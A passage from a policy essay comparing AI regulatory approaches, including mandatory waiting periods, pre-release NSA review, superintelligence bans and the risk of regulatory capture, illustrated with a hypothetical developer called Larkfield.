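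### Rules for every frontier developer

Another way to prevent favouritism is to restrict all frontier developers at once. Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block a risky training run.

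The waiting period leaves officials the least discretion, since nobody has to decide that Larkfield is more dangerous than its competitors. But someone has to define "much stronger", because without a clear measure Larkfield could improve its model in six small steps and never have to wait. The power to block training raises all the problems of an emergency order, and officials would have less evidence because they would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet.

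The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with a Republican, Mike Lawler, on 10 November, would require a review before release. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, whereas the Kill Switch bill treats the lack of a response as a refusal.

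This is a form of approval regulation, in which a company needs permission before it acts, as drug makers do. The requirement to apply treats all covered developers alike, but officials decide on each model separately, so they have more chances to favour one company than they would with an emergency power they used once in five years. They could approve Larkfield's model after 20 days and its rival's after 60, and have a technical explanation for both. A deadline limits the harm from such favouritism. Requiring the NSA to publish its test methods and apply them to every model would help more, although it couldn't publish the most sensitive ones.

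Some politicians would rather ban the most dangerous systems outright, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes emerging bipartisan support for ideas ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Under a ban, officials couldn't use licensing to favor their friends over their enemies. A ban also suits people who think no safeguards would be good enough.

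It is hard to define what a ban on superintelligence would cover. The ban would have to apply before training, when nobody can test the model, so officials would need a substitute measure such as the amount of compute, with all its faults. If they judged each training run individually instead, they would again be relying on their own discretion. The term is also unreliable. The Treasury's October proposal on outbound investment uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a ban that carelessly cross-referenced it could cover ordinary products such as shopping assistants.

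General rules therefore help most with unequal treatment and least with poor evidence. They make it harder to punish one company, because the official has to impose the same burden on its competitors. Unlike an order against one model, they also restrict developers who have done nothing dangerous. And because there are very few frontier developers, a rule that applies to all of them can still affect only one. For example, a 90-day wait that starts in the week Larkfield finishes its new model may delay only Larkfield.

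### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, but a new rival may not be able to. The government would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the leading developers or hope to. A company that helps write the tests can also make sure its own models pass.

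Supporters of regulation can answer that the heaviest duties needn't fall on newcomers. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers in the very large tier would need a licensed verifier. Amodei's waiting period would also slow Anthropic down. Anthropic would give up less if every competitor had to wait too, but the wait would give followers time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep them out.

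Leaving companies alone doesn't prevent capture either. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, which include internal and external safety auditors, as largely voluntary. When six large companies agree on their own obligations with the White House, a small competitor has less chance to object than it would in a public rulemaking.

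The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to prove that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their funding sources, and it asks Congress's auditors to check on this every year. But developers hire their own verifiers, and nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. A verifier could therefore be too lenient in order to keep a valuable client, with little risk to itself.

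Emergency powers are also vulnerable to capture. A developer with good access to the Secretary could report a fault in a rival's model without disclosing the same fault in its own. The Secretary might suspend the rival's model in good faith, and under the FRONTIER Act 45 days could pass before a judge asked whether the reporting developer's model had been tested too.
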